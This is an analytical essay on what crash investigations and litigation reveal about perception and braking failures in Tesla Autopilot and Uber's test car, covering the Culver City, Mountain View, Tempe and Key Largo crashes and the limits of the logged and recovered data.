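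These explanations can all be true at once. An odd shape could have kept the camera's score low, which would have left the radar echo unconfirmed and the filter active. A longer view might have given the score time to rise. Investigators would need intermediate data from the crash, or tests that change one thing at a time, to separate these explanations.

| Explanation | Data that would support it | Test that would isolate it |
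|---|---|---|
| Too little viewing time | Scores rising from image to image, with a track still forming at impact | The same approach with no vehicle ahead |
| Unusual shape and angle | Scores that stay low while the fire engine fills more and more of the picture | An ordinary car in its place, or the fire engine parked straight |
| Radar filtering | A strong early echo that the software labelled stationary and discarded | The same radar data with the filter relaxed |
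| Camera and radar failing to agree | Steady detections from both sensors that the software never matched | The same detections with a looser matching rule |

Only the last two tests need recordings from the crash. Engineers could stage the first two on a track with a similar car and the same software, whose exact version NTSB lists. The brief reports no such test. Its readers have only the owner's manual, which warned that cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle after a cut-out. The manual said this applied "especially" above 50 mph, but the Culver City car was traveling at 21 mph.

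### Mountain View: a car that steered itself out of its lane

On 23 March 2018, the driver of a 2017 Tesla Model X was heading to work in a carpool lane on US Highway 101. To its left, a second carpool lane led off the highway to another road. A gore, a long triangle of pavement not meant for traffic, separated the two lanes. It began where a solid white line split in two and ended 630 feet later at a concrete barrier. In front of the barrier stood a crash attenuator, a device that collapses to slow a car gradually, but another car had crushed it 11 days earlier. The Tesla hit the attenuator at 71 mph, and the driver died.

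The vehicle log survived the battery fire that followed. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) prints its entries for the last 15 seconds, at one per second. These are the ones that matter most:

| Time before impact | Speed | Distance to attenuator | Distance to vehicle ahead | Steering wheel angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 s | 64.2 mph | 654 ft | 84 ft | 1.6° left |
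| 5.9 s | 64.1 mph | 560 ft | 82 ft | 5.6° left |
| 4.9 s | 63.1 mph | 466 ft | 80 ft | 0.8° left |
| 3.9 s | 61.9 mph | 375 ft | None | 0.3° right |
| 2.9 s | 62.4 mph | 284 ft | None | 1.1° right |
| 1.9 s | 65.3 mph | 190 ft | None | 1.0° right |
| 0.9 s | 68.4 mph | 92 ft | None | 3.8° left |

The car steered left within about a second of the point where the white line split. If the gore widened evenly, its two edge lines were only about two feet apart there. Autosteer detected no force from the driver's hands then or afterwards. The wheel then returned almost to centre, and by 3.9 seconds the car was travelling down the gore about midway between its edge lines, as if in a lane.

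At that moment the vehicle ahead also disappeared from the log, because the Tesla, rather than the other vehicle, had moved aside. An oncoming car's dashcam filmed a sedan continuing in the carpool lane while the Tesla travelled in the gore. The cruise control accelerated, as it had at Culver City, this time towards its 75 mph setting. Autosteer was also supposed to use the vehicle directly in front as a guide, and for the first second or so of the drift the system still detected that vehicle, about 80 feet ahead. Its position could have shown that the Tesla was leaving its lane. The log does not record how the software weighed that position against the painted lines.

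FCW and AEB did not activate. NTSB concluded that they "were not designed to, and did not, detect" the attenuator, which is not a vehicle. In June 2018 Tesla added a function that warns and brakes when the camera detects that the drivable space ahead is ending. The function can respond to some unknown objects and does not need radar confirmation, so it partly addresses the limits that Tesla had also described in the Culver City case.

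### What supported the finding about vision software

The NTSB found that Autosteer took the car into the gore because of "limitations of the Tesla Autopilot vision system's processing software" in its ability "to accurately maintain the appropriate lane of travel". The statement of probable cause shortens this to "system limitations". But in the analysis behind both, the board concedes that "an exact reason is not known".

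The most obvious data to check would be the lane the system predicted, but the printed log has no column for lane lines. NTSB had to infer the predicted lane from other evidence, including the system's design. Autosteer follows a lane that the vision software predicts, and nobody was applying force to the wheel, so when the car steered out of its lane, the software had probably predicted the lane wrongly. This inference is sound, but it adds little to the fact that the car left its lane. It also assumes that the steering worked, which investigators could not check because of the crash and fire damage. The wheel did straighten once the car was between the gore's lines, which suggests that the steering was following a path, though the wrong one.

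Four days after the Mountain View crash, investigators drove past the site at about the same time of day. The line on the right side of the gore, which marked the left edge of the Tesla's lane, had faded over the first half of the gore, and the line on the left side was clearer. Tesla's engineers suspected that the system had briefly lost its lane prediction, had identified the stronger line on the left of the gore, or both. Most of the technical explanation came from Tesla, which kept answering questions after NTSB removed it as a formal party to the investigation for breaking the terms of its agreement.

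The engineers' guess covers two different faults. A system that loses the lane lines lacks the information it needs to steer and should alert the driver, but one that follows the wrong line may have a high confidence score, so nothing would trigger an alert. The car gave no warning and held a steady course down the gore for about three seconds, which fits the second fault somewhat better. Later in the same report, however, NTSB drops the engineers' hedge and writes that the system "momentarily lost lane line prediction". According to a press account in the AI Incident Database, an online collection of reports about harm involving AI, the car drifted as one line faded and then picked up a clearer one. Either account may be right, but the printed log is not enough to confirm them.

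The best evidence against a one-off fault is that the car seems to have made the same error on earlier drives. NTSB reviewed 15 days of the car's log for the driver's commute. On 27 February and 19 March, Autosteer had steered left at what appeared to be the same place, and each time the driver corrected it within two seconds. On 19 March he texted a friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". The log held no GPS positions, so investigators had to infer the location from his usual route and timing. The press account reports eleven swerves at a similar location, a figure the family's lawyers took from internal Tesla data and cited in court.

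Repetition makes a random mechanical failure less likely and suggests that something lasting about the place was involved. The February incident also happened before a service centre installed new software on 12 March, so the weakness was probably not limited to one version. Human drivers had trouble there too. Vehicles had damaged the attenuator at least 12 times since 2006, and it needed more than twice as many repairs as any other at a left exit in that highway district. People hit barriers for many reasons, but this record is at least consistent with a confusing fork in the road.

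The repeated swerves don't establish that the faded line was the cause. The fork was also there every morning, and the low sun was there in clear weather. At the time of the crash, the sun was about 6 degrees to the left of the camera's direction and 26 degrees above the horizon. Investigators judged by eye that the glare was minor and the lines were visible, but NTSB says it could not determine the effect on the camera. Comparing the mornings when Autopilot swerved with any when it passed the gore safely would be more informative, because the paint and the layout would have stayed nearly the same while the traffic and the car's position in its lane varied. NTSB gives no count of safe passes, and the comparison would need camera images from both kinds of morning.

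Tesla did answer one counterfactual question, telling NTSB that chevrons painted across the gore would not have changed Autosteer's behaviour with the software then installed. If that is correct, the software did not use a marking meant to keep human drivers out. The report does not say whether Tesla tested this or inferred it from the design.

Two days after the service visit, Tesla released a revised version of the software, with changes meant to improve the recognition of poor and faded lane markings. It tried 13 times to send the update to this car before the crash, but each attempt failed because of a poor connection. Running the same approach to the barrier through the old and new versions was possible in principle and would have shown more directly whether the changes mattered, but the NTSB says it is unknown whether they would have prevented the crash. Driving test cars past the site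 would soon have been a poor substitute, because the highway department repainted the lines.

The Mountain View evidence only partly answers the four questions. For output, the log gives the steering angle every second but not the predicted lane that produced it. The failure occurred at some stage between the camera image and the chosen path. The network may have failed to detect the faded line, or later software may have had both lines and picked the wrong one. Among the features of the scene, the faded line is the most likely cause, but no test has confirmed it. The report doesn't cover training. The update shows that Tesla thought its handling of faded markings could be better, but not whether it trained the network on more pictures of worn paint or changed the software around the network.

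### Why only one cause mentions system limitations

NTSB attributed the Culver City crash to the driver's failure to respond to the fire engine, due to inattention and overreliance on the system; an Autopilot design that "permitted the driver to disengage from the driving task"; and his use of Autopilot against the manufacturer's guidance. The log shows that the system detected his hands on the wheel for only 51 seconds of the last 13 minutes 48 seconds. NTSB's brief says the system could not immediately detect the fire engine, but it does not list this as a cause. For the Mountain View crash, NTSB first cited Autopilot steering the car into the gore because of system limitations, and then the driver, who was probably distracted by a game on his phone.

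The board's explanations of the two crashes probably differ because the cars behaved differently. Better perception data cannot account for the difference, because neither investigation reports any camera scores or detections. At Mountain View the system steered when the driver had not asked it to, and a statement of cause that omitted this would have made little sense. At Culver City the system failed to brake in a situation where its manual warned that it might not, so the board could describe the crash as a driver neglecting to supervise a limited system. The missed fire engine and the misread lane may both have come from a network that had learned too little about an unusual scene, but only the misread lane showed clearly in a log of steering and speed.

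## A log of changing classifications: the Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

The records from the four Tesla crashes mostly show what the cars did, and investigators had to infer from that what the software had perceived. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 recorded its software's perceptions and predictions. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists which sensor detected her, how the software classified her, and where it predicted she would go.

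The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system, which used a roof-mounted lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. On routes Uber had mapped, the system did all the driving, while an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. the car was heading north on Mill Avenue at about 45 mph. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, on a stretch with street lighting but no marked crosswalk. The operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about a second before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

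The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety management as one of the contributing factors. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to begin reacting. As with the Tesla crashes, these findings do not establish what the software was doing in the meantime.

### Six seconds of classifications

The software could class an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown.

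| Time before impact | Sensor | Assigned class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Lidar | Other | Static |
| 4.2 s | Lidar | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 s | Lidar | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Lidar | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 s | Lidar | Bicycle | Static |
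| 2.5 s | Lidar | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 s | Lidar | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 s | Lidar | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 s | Lidar | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Investigators still depended on Uber for this history. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document in the public crash file, they assembled it from Uber's summary of the data and a playback that Uber provided at their request.

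The car slowed from 45 to 39 mph over the last four seconds because the software had planned a right turn at the next junction. In a log of speed alone, this would have looked like a reaction to the pedestrian.

### How a change of class erased her movement

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a "goal", an assumption about where objects of that class usually head. For example, it assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as standing still and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way.

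Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. This is a serious loss, because a single position contains no information about movement. Estimating a sideways speed $v_y$ takes at least two positions, separated by a time $\Delta t$:

$$v_y \approx \frac{y(t) - y(t - \Delta t)}{\Delta t}$$

The dimensions of the road give a rough idea of what the software discarded. Herzberg was about 10 feet from the median when the radar first detected her, and the middle of the lane where the car hit her is about 40 feet from it, so she was crossing at about 5.4 feet a second. By 3.9 seconds before impact, the lidar had been detecting her for 1.3 seconds, during which she would have walked about seven feet. Extending her path over those seven feet in a straight line at the same speed puts her in the middle of the car's lane when the car arrived.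 At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was still 243 feet away, and braking within Uber's limits would have stopped it in about 140 feet.

But the software had changed the class from "other" to "vehicle" 0.3 seconds earlier, so it had only the positions since then, a movement of about a foot and a half. From these it predicted that the "vehicle" would drive along the left lane. Over the next second or so the class switched several more times, and each time the software started again without the earlier positions.

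Lost history can't be the whole explanation. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the software kept classifying Herzberg as a bicycle while she walked about six feet closer to the car's lane. For nearly all of that time, it still predicted that she would continue along the left lane. The assumed goal of a bicycle in a traffic lane seems to have outweighed more than a second of sideways movement. The NTSB does not explain how the software weighed the two.

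Similarly, the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road when they were away from a marked crossing. It could still use their measured speed to predict that they would cross, but only if it kept detecting them and classifying them as pedestrians. So a correct classification would have helped Herzberg only if the software had maintained it.

### A second without emergency braking

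At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of an object it had classified as static. Herzberg kept walking, and 0.3 seconds later the plan no longer worked. The software then registered an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation where avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s² or jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) above 5 m/s³.

In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. The delay gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and gave the operator time to take over, although the software did not alert her during it. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the software would brake up to its limit only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow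 the car gently. In Tempe, it began this response 0.2 seconds before impact.

Removing the delay alone would have changed little. The collision was already unavoidable within the software's limits when the delay began, so the rule against braking hard only to soften an impact would have applied immediately. The operator would have heard the alert a second earlier, which might have helped somewhat. The jerk limit of 5 m/s³ was also an obstacle, because deceleration would have taken 1.4 seconds to build from zero to 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained.

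The Volvo also had its own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could respond to pedestrians, but Uber had set them to switch off whenever its own system was driving. Uber and Volvo said the two sets of radars might interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

### What Uber could change

Because the log showed each step, investigators could connect the crash to particular design choices. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed all of these:

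| At the time of the crash | After the changes |
|---|---|
| A new class discards earlier positions | Earlier positions count even when the class changes |
| Pedestrians away from crossings have no goal of crossing | Crossing there is a possible goal |
| One-second delay in an emergency | No delay |
| No emergency braking just to reduce the severity of a crash | Emergency braking allowed for this purpose |
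| Jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | Jerk limit of 20 m/s³ |
| Volvo's FCW and AEB off during automated driving | Both on |

Nobody outside Tesla could have written such a table for Delray Beach, where the only public explanation is that the system did not "consistently detect and track" the truck. Every row in the Uber table also describes a rule or setting that an engineer can understand and edit without retraining a network.

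### Why "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle"?

The log does not show why the software gave Herzberg the labels it did. NTSB remarks that "object identification is a challenging task for any ADS" (automated driving system). That is true, but it applies equally to objects the software classifies correctly, so it does not explain these labels.

Elsewhere NTSB writes that the system never classed her as a pedestrian because she was away from a crossing and the design did not consider jaywalkers. NBC Boston quoted a stronger statement from one of the board's documents, that the car could not "classify an object as a pedestrian unless that object was near a crosswalk". If this is correct, a hand-written rule explains the missing pedestrian label. But it conflicts with the board's own analysis, which describes software that could identify pedestrians but did not include jaywalking among their possible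 goals. The provision for predicting the path of a pedestrian away from a crossing would also make no sense if the software could never apply the pedestrian label there. The rule probably concerned goals, not classes. Even a ban on the pedestrian label would not explain why the software switched among the others.

*NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality*, a commentary on the preliminary findings, notes that "unknown" is common for the first, distant detections of an object. That could explain the label from the lidar's first detection, which came at roughly 325 feet, close to the board's figure of at least 328 feet for the lidar's range. It does not explain the return to "other" at 1.5 seconds, when Herzberg was only about 90 feet away.

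The label "bicycle" was partly right, since Herzberg was pushing one. She had it on her left, which put her between it and the car, so from the car its wheels would have stuck out in front of and behind her. A cyclist riding across the road has a similar outline. The label "vehicle" is harder to explain. She was walking where cars normally drive, which would matter if the classifier took an object's location into account, but NTSB does not describe the classifier's inputs.

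As at Delray Beach, the published record leaves out the scores. If "vehicle" scored 0.41 and "other" 0.40, small fluctuations in the lidar data could swap them, and the switching would indicate little more than an uncertain classification. If "vehicle" instead fell from 0.9 to 0.1 within a tenth of a second, something specific in the data probably changed, and engineers could look for it.

The published history leaves out even more about the cameras. The system classified objects by fusing lidar, radar and camera data, but the history attributes every class to the radar or the lidar. Herzberg becomes visible in the forward camera's video only about two seconds before impact. The published record doesn't show how the camera software classified her then, or whether its output affected the fused result. NTSB also doesn't say whether the classifier was a neural network or what examples Uber had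 trained it on.

### Explaining the system and explaining the network

The Tempe investigation succeeded in giving a system-level explanation but hardly attempted another kind. A system-level explanation traces how an output led to harm through the rules and components around it. For example, the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions when her class changed, so it missed that she was crossing. An engineer can check this explanation against the design and the log.

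A network-level explanation gives the reason a learned component produced a particular output from its input. A hypothetical explanation for Tempe might be that the bicycle's frame merged with Herzberg's legs in the lidar data, and that the training set had few examples of people pushing bicycles. A history of labels cannot confirm or refute this. To test it, investigators would need the original sensor data and the classifier, and they would have to rerun the classifier with the bicycle removed from the data or retrain it on a changed training set.

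The system-level explanation answers two of the four questions, namely what output the software produced and at which stage it went wrong. The network-level explanation would have to identify which feature of the scene changed the classification and why training left the classifier sensitive to it.

### Is the system-level explanation enough for prevention?

An engineer could reasonably argue that the labels don't matter, because classifiers will always make some mistakes and the system should be built to stay safe when they do. The NTSB takes roughly this view, criticising Uber for failing to manage a limitation it should have expected, not for having an imperfect classifier. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators said they routinely met jaywalkers. The estimate from Herzberg's walking speed also supports the argument, since a straight line through her positions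 would have predicted the collision however the software classified her.

Tests of the Volvo's own safety system also support it. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with the car's forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking switched on. With no help from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. But the simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it did not test perception. A track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research is better evidence because it used a real XC90 and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

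Uber's test of its revised software is hard to interpret because accounts of how it was run differ. Uber reported that a September 2018 version classed Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross. It would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact, preventing the crash. The *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the test as a simulation using the sensor data from the crash, which would make it a replay. In the final report, NTSB writes only that Uber simulated the circumstances, which could mean an artificial scene that might lack whatever in the original data had confused the classifier.

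The new version also contained "other changes" that NTSB does not list. Since this version got the label right, its success does not show that the new rules would have been enough with the old, unstable labels. To test that, Uber would have had to run the old classifier with the new rules, and NTSB reports no such run. The new version's success also doesn't explain why the old classifier got the labels wrong.

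Another proposal is to react before the class is certain. In *Savvy*, Shoker, Yasmin and Esteves-Verissimo (2024) argue that perception software produces a detailed answer, but too late. They propose that it first detect that something is an obstacle, then add detail if time allows. The idea is sensible, but their diagnosis uses the preliminary report's timings of 6 and 1.3 seconds and fits the final log poorly. Uber's software had a coarse answer 5.2 seconds before impact, when it classed Herzberg as "other". That answer was useless because the software treated unknown objects as stationary.

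The system-level explanation was probably enough for a crash like this one, but only because the lidar detected Herzberg early and tracked her until impact. Keeping an object's history doesn't help if the network never detects the object, which may have happened with the trailer at Williston. It also doesn't help with a person standing at the kerb who is about to step out, because there is no movement to extrapolate and the person's classification is one of the few clues to what they may do next.

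Braking more readily also works only if perception is usually right. Uber told investigators that false emergencies had caused no increase in hard braking since it removed the delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. At 45 mph the car needs more than three times the braking distance, so the software has to start braking while objects are much farther away and the labels may be less reliable. To know whether the false alarms would return at that speed, Uber would need to understand when its classifier fails, which it could not learn from the Tempe log.

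## Recovered perception data: the Key Largo crash of 2019

Uber gave investigators a record of what its software had detected. In the lawsuit over a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, experts for the victims had to extract similar data from a Tesla's Autopilot computer themselves. The data show that the car detected the vehicle it was about to hit. In the Williston crash, no one could establish that the car had detected the trailer.

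The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the undisputed facts in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a 2019 Model S along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road that ends at a T-junction. Autopilot was steering and limited its cruise control to 45 mph on this kind of road, but McGee had pressed the accelerator and was doing 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light, went straight through the junction and hit the side of a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into Naibel Benavides Leon, who died, and Dillon Angulo, who was seriously injured. McGee later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at that speed.

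### How stored outputs become an augmented video

According to Kushner's *Paint It Black* (2026), a magazine account of the case, the snapshot on the Autopilot computer held five seconds of video from before the airbags deployed, along with data from which engineers could reconstruct what the software was perceiving. Tesla told the plaintiffs it had no snapshot, so about five years after the crash the plaintiffs' experts copied the files directly from the computer's chips. The plaintiffs' lawyers accused Tesla of hiding or losing key evidence. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had not believed the data existed (Michigan Public, 2025).

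An augmented video combines the two parts of a snapshot by drawing the software's stored outputs over the camera images. Published accounts of the case don't describe the drawing tool, but the geometry is standard. If the software stored an object's position as $X$ metres to the side and $Z$ metres ahead of the camera, the object belongs at horizontal pixel

$$u = f\,\frac{X}{Z} + u_0$$

where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels and $u_0$ is the middle column of the image. With an invented focal length of 1,000 pixels, the side of a 5-metre vehicle would be 50 pixels wide at 100 metres and 250 pixels wide at 20 metres. The tool draws a box of that size and adds lines for the lane, the edge of the drivable space and the planned path. It only has to read stored numbers, so nobody needs to run the network again.

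Kushner describes a video that experts could step through a hundredth of a second at a time. The Tesla covered less than a foot in each step. The Mach-E in Philadelphia logged the vehicle ahead five times a second, so at 62 mph the Mach-E would have travelled 18 feet between entries. The Wall Street Journal has used similarly recovered data to study other Tesla crashes.

### What the car detected

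By the time of the court's order, Tesla and the plaintiffs agreed that the car had detected a stop sign, the stop line, the road's edge, the end of the drivable space, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe. They also agreed that forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking never activated, although both could work at up to 90 mph. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot shut itself off and showed a visual alert, but the car did not record why.

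Kushner adds that a yellow line showing the planned path "began lurching wildly" as the car approached the junction, and at one point led straight into the Tahoe. He compares this to software "desperately cycling through options". That comparison is his interpretation, and the line's observed movement alone cannot confirm it.

Descriptions of the video differ in ways that matter for its use as evidence. Kushner mentions a glimpse of two pedestrians, but the court's list has only one. The images may show both people even though the software detected only one. An augmented video shows the camera image and the software's output together, so a viewer can easily confuse what was visible with what was detected. Mary Cummings, an expert on autonomous systems who testified for the plaintiffs, also listed a minivan among the detected objects. The Tahoe is a large SUV, so "minivan" may have been the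 software's label for it or her own description.

The timing of the detections is harder to establish. Cummings gave one distance from the video, a stop sign 61.16 metres ahead. Tesla's expert Ryan Harrington later recreated the junction on a test track, with the stop sign 81.5 feet before the traffic light and the Tahoe's rear wheel about 56 feet beyond it. Combining these figures gives a rough timeline, assuming a steady 62 mph, a dry road and hard braking at 0.8 g:

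| Event or requirement | Distance to the Tahoe | Time before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum range of the collision warning, according to the owner's manual | 525 ft | 5.8 s |
| Stop sign 61.16 m ahead | About 340 ft | 3.7 s |
| Distance a driver needs to stop, with a 1.5-second reaction | About 300 ft | 3.3 s |
| Distance the car needs to stop with immediate hard braking | About 160 ft | 1.8 s |
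| Autopilot shuts off | About 150 ft | 1.65 s |

If the software had detected the Tahoe by the time the stop sign was 61 metres away, a warning would have given an alert driver just enough room to stop. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who also testified for the plaintiffs, said there was time to avoid the crash or at least reduce the speed of impact. Reducing the speed would have taken much less time than avoiding the crash. Hard braking from the point where Autopilot shut off would have cut the impact speed to roughly 16 mph, ignoring the time brakes take to build pressure. But the court's order doesn't give the time when the software first detected the Tahoe, the most important figure for judging whether the software could have prevented the crash.

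### From missing the Tahoe to not reacting

Before the recovery, the plaintiffs had forward-camera video of the car running the stop sign, but no record of what the software had detected. It would have been reasonable to suspect that the network had missed the Tahoe. The Tahoe was black, the road was dark, and the camera faced the vehicle's side, which was partly hidden behind the signs at the end of the road. A network trained mainly on the rears of vehicles in daylight could easily have given it a low score.

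The recovered data largely rule out that explanation. The software's output included the Tahoe, so its score had passed whatever threshold applied for at least part of the approach. The network might still have detected it too late or too intermittently, as Tesla said of the truck at Delray Beach. But the recovered data shifted the dispute mostly to why the car did not react to an object it had detected.

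Before braking for an object it has detected, emergency braking software typically checks that the object has persisted long enough to be considered real, that it is in the car's path and of a kind the software should respond to, and that the driver is not already dealing with it. If any check fails, the software does not brake, even though the video still shows a box around the object.

The rule for combining sensors could also have blocked a response. A 2019 Tesla probably used radar as well as cameras. Kushner writes that Tesla had "bet everything on cameras alone", but he also says in the same article that Autopilot used radar. The court's order quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, describing a forward radar that worked with the camera. Tesla's account of the Delray Beach crash, eight weeks earlier, described a failure to match the camera's detections with radar data. Neither Kushner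 nor the court states what sensors McGee's car had or what its radar measured. If emergency braking needed both sensors to agree, the car could have failed to brake even though the camera detected the Tahoe, because the radar software filtered it out as part of the roadside.

### Tesla's case

Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He had told a 911 operator that he dropped his phone and wasn't looking, and he told officers that he had run the stop sign. He accepted that it was his job, not the car's, to respond to signs and lights. The plaintiffs' experts agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash, and that McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid it in the last five seconds.

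Tesla also said that McGee had overridden the cruise control for more than 30 seconds by pressing the accelerator. The log supports this, since the car displayed a notice 66 seconds before impact that cruise control would not brake. Tesla argued that the override also disabled emergency braking, which the plaintiffs disputed.

Tesla argued, much as it had after the Florida trailer crashes, that it had designed FCW and AEB to prevent collisions with a vehicle ahead in the same lane, not with the side of a stationary one. According to Kushner, Tesla's representative Eloy Rubio Blanco testified at the trial that in 2019 the company's AEB would not activate for a collision at a T-junction. Tesla also said the plaintiffs' experts had not explained how a detection would lead to action in this car. This was a fair criticism, because the boxes in the video could not show this.

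Tesla offered Harrington's tests of a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo to support its claim that no 2019 car would have prevented the crash. The District Court excluded his daytime tests, in which the cars approached the rear of a target at 25 mph, as too different from the crash. It admitted his night tests, in which they approached the side of a target at about 60 mph. Some of these used a Tahoe partly hidden by signs. The tests are relevant to what the industry could do at the time, but none used a Tesla or a car with its driver assistance switched on. They also measured warnings and braking, so they cannot show whether a car failed to detect the Tahoe or detected it without warning or braking.

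The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with other business groups in support of Tesla's appeal, gives false alarms as a reason for such a limit, since braking for hazards outside the lane would add more of them. Uber delayed its emergency braking because of the same worry. But false alarms are a weaker reason for leaving out a warning, because a false warning annoys the driver without stopping the car.

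### The plaintiffs' reply

The plaintiffs answered that Autopilot was still driving. Both sides agreed that Autopilot stays engaged when the driver presses the accelerator up to 20% of the way, and that McGee had not pressed it further. The car was still steering, so the claim in the Chamber's brief that he "overrode every safety feature" is overstated. The override also cannot fully explain the missing collision warning. Software might reasonably hold off braking while the driver is pressing the accelerator, but a warning would not conflict with anything the driver is doing.

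They also argued that the design limit was itself a defect. Under Florida law, a product can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, even if the plaintiffs cannot point to a better design. McGee said he had expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car. Musk had said in 2016 that radar would let a Tesla brake for any large or dense object, whether or not the vision system recognised it. Musk thought this would probably work better with Autopilot on, because the computer would know the car's likely path. The Tahoe fits his description, but he was stating an expectation, which doesn't establish what McGee's software could do more than two years later.

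Much of the plaintiffs' case was unrelated to perception. Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and relied on force applied to the steering wheel to judge whether they were paying attention. In three months, McGee's car had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention, but he could restore it by stopping, shifting into park and setting off again.

The Key Largo car detected the end of the drivable space, but Kushner reports that the braking function Tesla had added for this after the Mountain View crash never engaged. The override may have disabled it, or the function may not have covered this speed or situation. Tesla's design argument about vehicles ahead in the same lane is not enough to explain why the function did not engage, because it was meant to respond to the end of the road itself.

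The plaintiffs' experts could not explain why the car had not reacted either. Moore's report listed the likely reasons as the Tahoe's orientation, visual noise, lighting, a lack of information about free space and lanes, and the car's speed. Several of these concern perception, so even a witness for the plaintiffs did not attribute the failure entirely to what happened after the detection. Cummings said it was unclear whether Autopilot had suppressed automatic emergency braking or that system had failed independently. The plaintiffs' lawyers called the relationship between the two systems "opaque".

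### A verdict without a mechanism

The court still let both experts testify about the car's failure to warn or brake. Judge Beth Bloom ruled that Cummings did not need to explain how Autopilot interacted with the other systems, because it was enough to say that the car had not performed as a reasonable consumer would expect. The ruling makes sense in a product liability case, but it meant the trial could end without anyone establishing why the car failed to react.

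On 1 August 2025, the jury found that Tesla had sold the car with a defect that was a legal cause of the harm. It assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee. The damages against Tesla came to about $243 million, made up of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages.

Accounts differ on what the jury accepted. The Chamber's brief lists three missing technologies: a restriction on where Autopilot could operate, camera-based driver monitoring, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. Kushner lists the first two and misleading marketing, but not automatic braking. A juror could have found Tesla liable without deciding that the car should have braked for the Tahoe, so the verdict is weak evidence about how the software failed.

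Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supported" it, as Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending and was last updated on 9 July 2026.

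### What a drawn box leaves out

A box around the Tahoe proves that the software output an object at that position, but it does not show how confident the network was unless the snapshot also stored the score. Suppose the drawing tool shows every detection that scores above 0.5, but emergency braking requires 0.9. A Tahoe that scored 0.55 would get the same box as one that scored 0.95, but only the second could trigger the brakes. The Mach-E's AEB had a similar confidence requirement.

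The overlay also leaves out the candidates that the software discarded. If the software detected only one of the two pedestrians, the other may have scored just below the threshold, or the network may have produced no candidate there. The video would look the same in both cases. The published descriptions don't indicate whether the snapshot contained any scores.

A box also does not show that the planner treated the object as a hazard. The path may have lurched because the planner was avoiding the Tahoe, or because the lane markings ended at the junction. To find out, engineers would need to replay the approach with the Tahoe removed and see whether the path changed.

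The moment when the path pointed straight at the Tahoe has a possible explanation that does not involve the Tahoe either. Suppose engineers train a network to output a single path by minimising the squared distance between its prediction $\hat{y}$ and the sideways position $y$ that human drivers reached. The best prediction is then the average:

$$\hat{y} = \mathbb{E}[y]$$

At a T-junction where half the drivers end up 10 metres to the left and half 10 metres to the right, a network that predicts the average path would predict one straight ahead, off the end of the road. A network that instead chooses between separate left and right paths can jump from one to the other when their scores are close. Either design could produce a strange path at this junction, but the published evidence does not show which design Tesla used, if either.

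An unstable path could also explain the missing warning. If the software warns only when an object stays in the planned path for, say, half a second, and the path kept swinging across the Tahoe, the Tahoe might never have stayed in it long enough. The network would then have detected the Tahoe correctly, and the collision warning would have worked as programmed, without the car giving an alarm. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits everything the published accounts report about the video.

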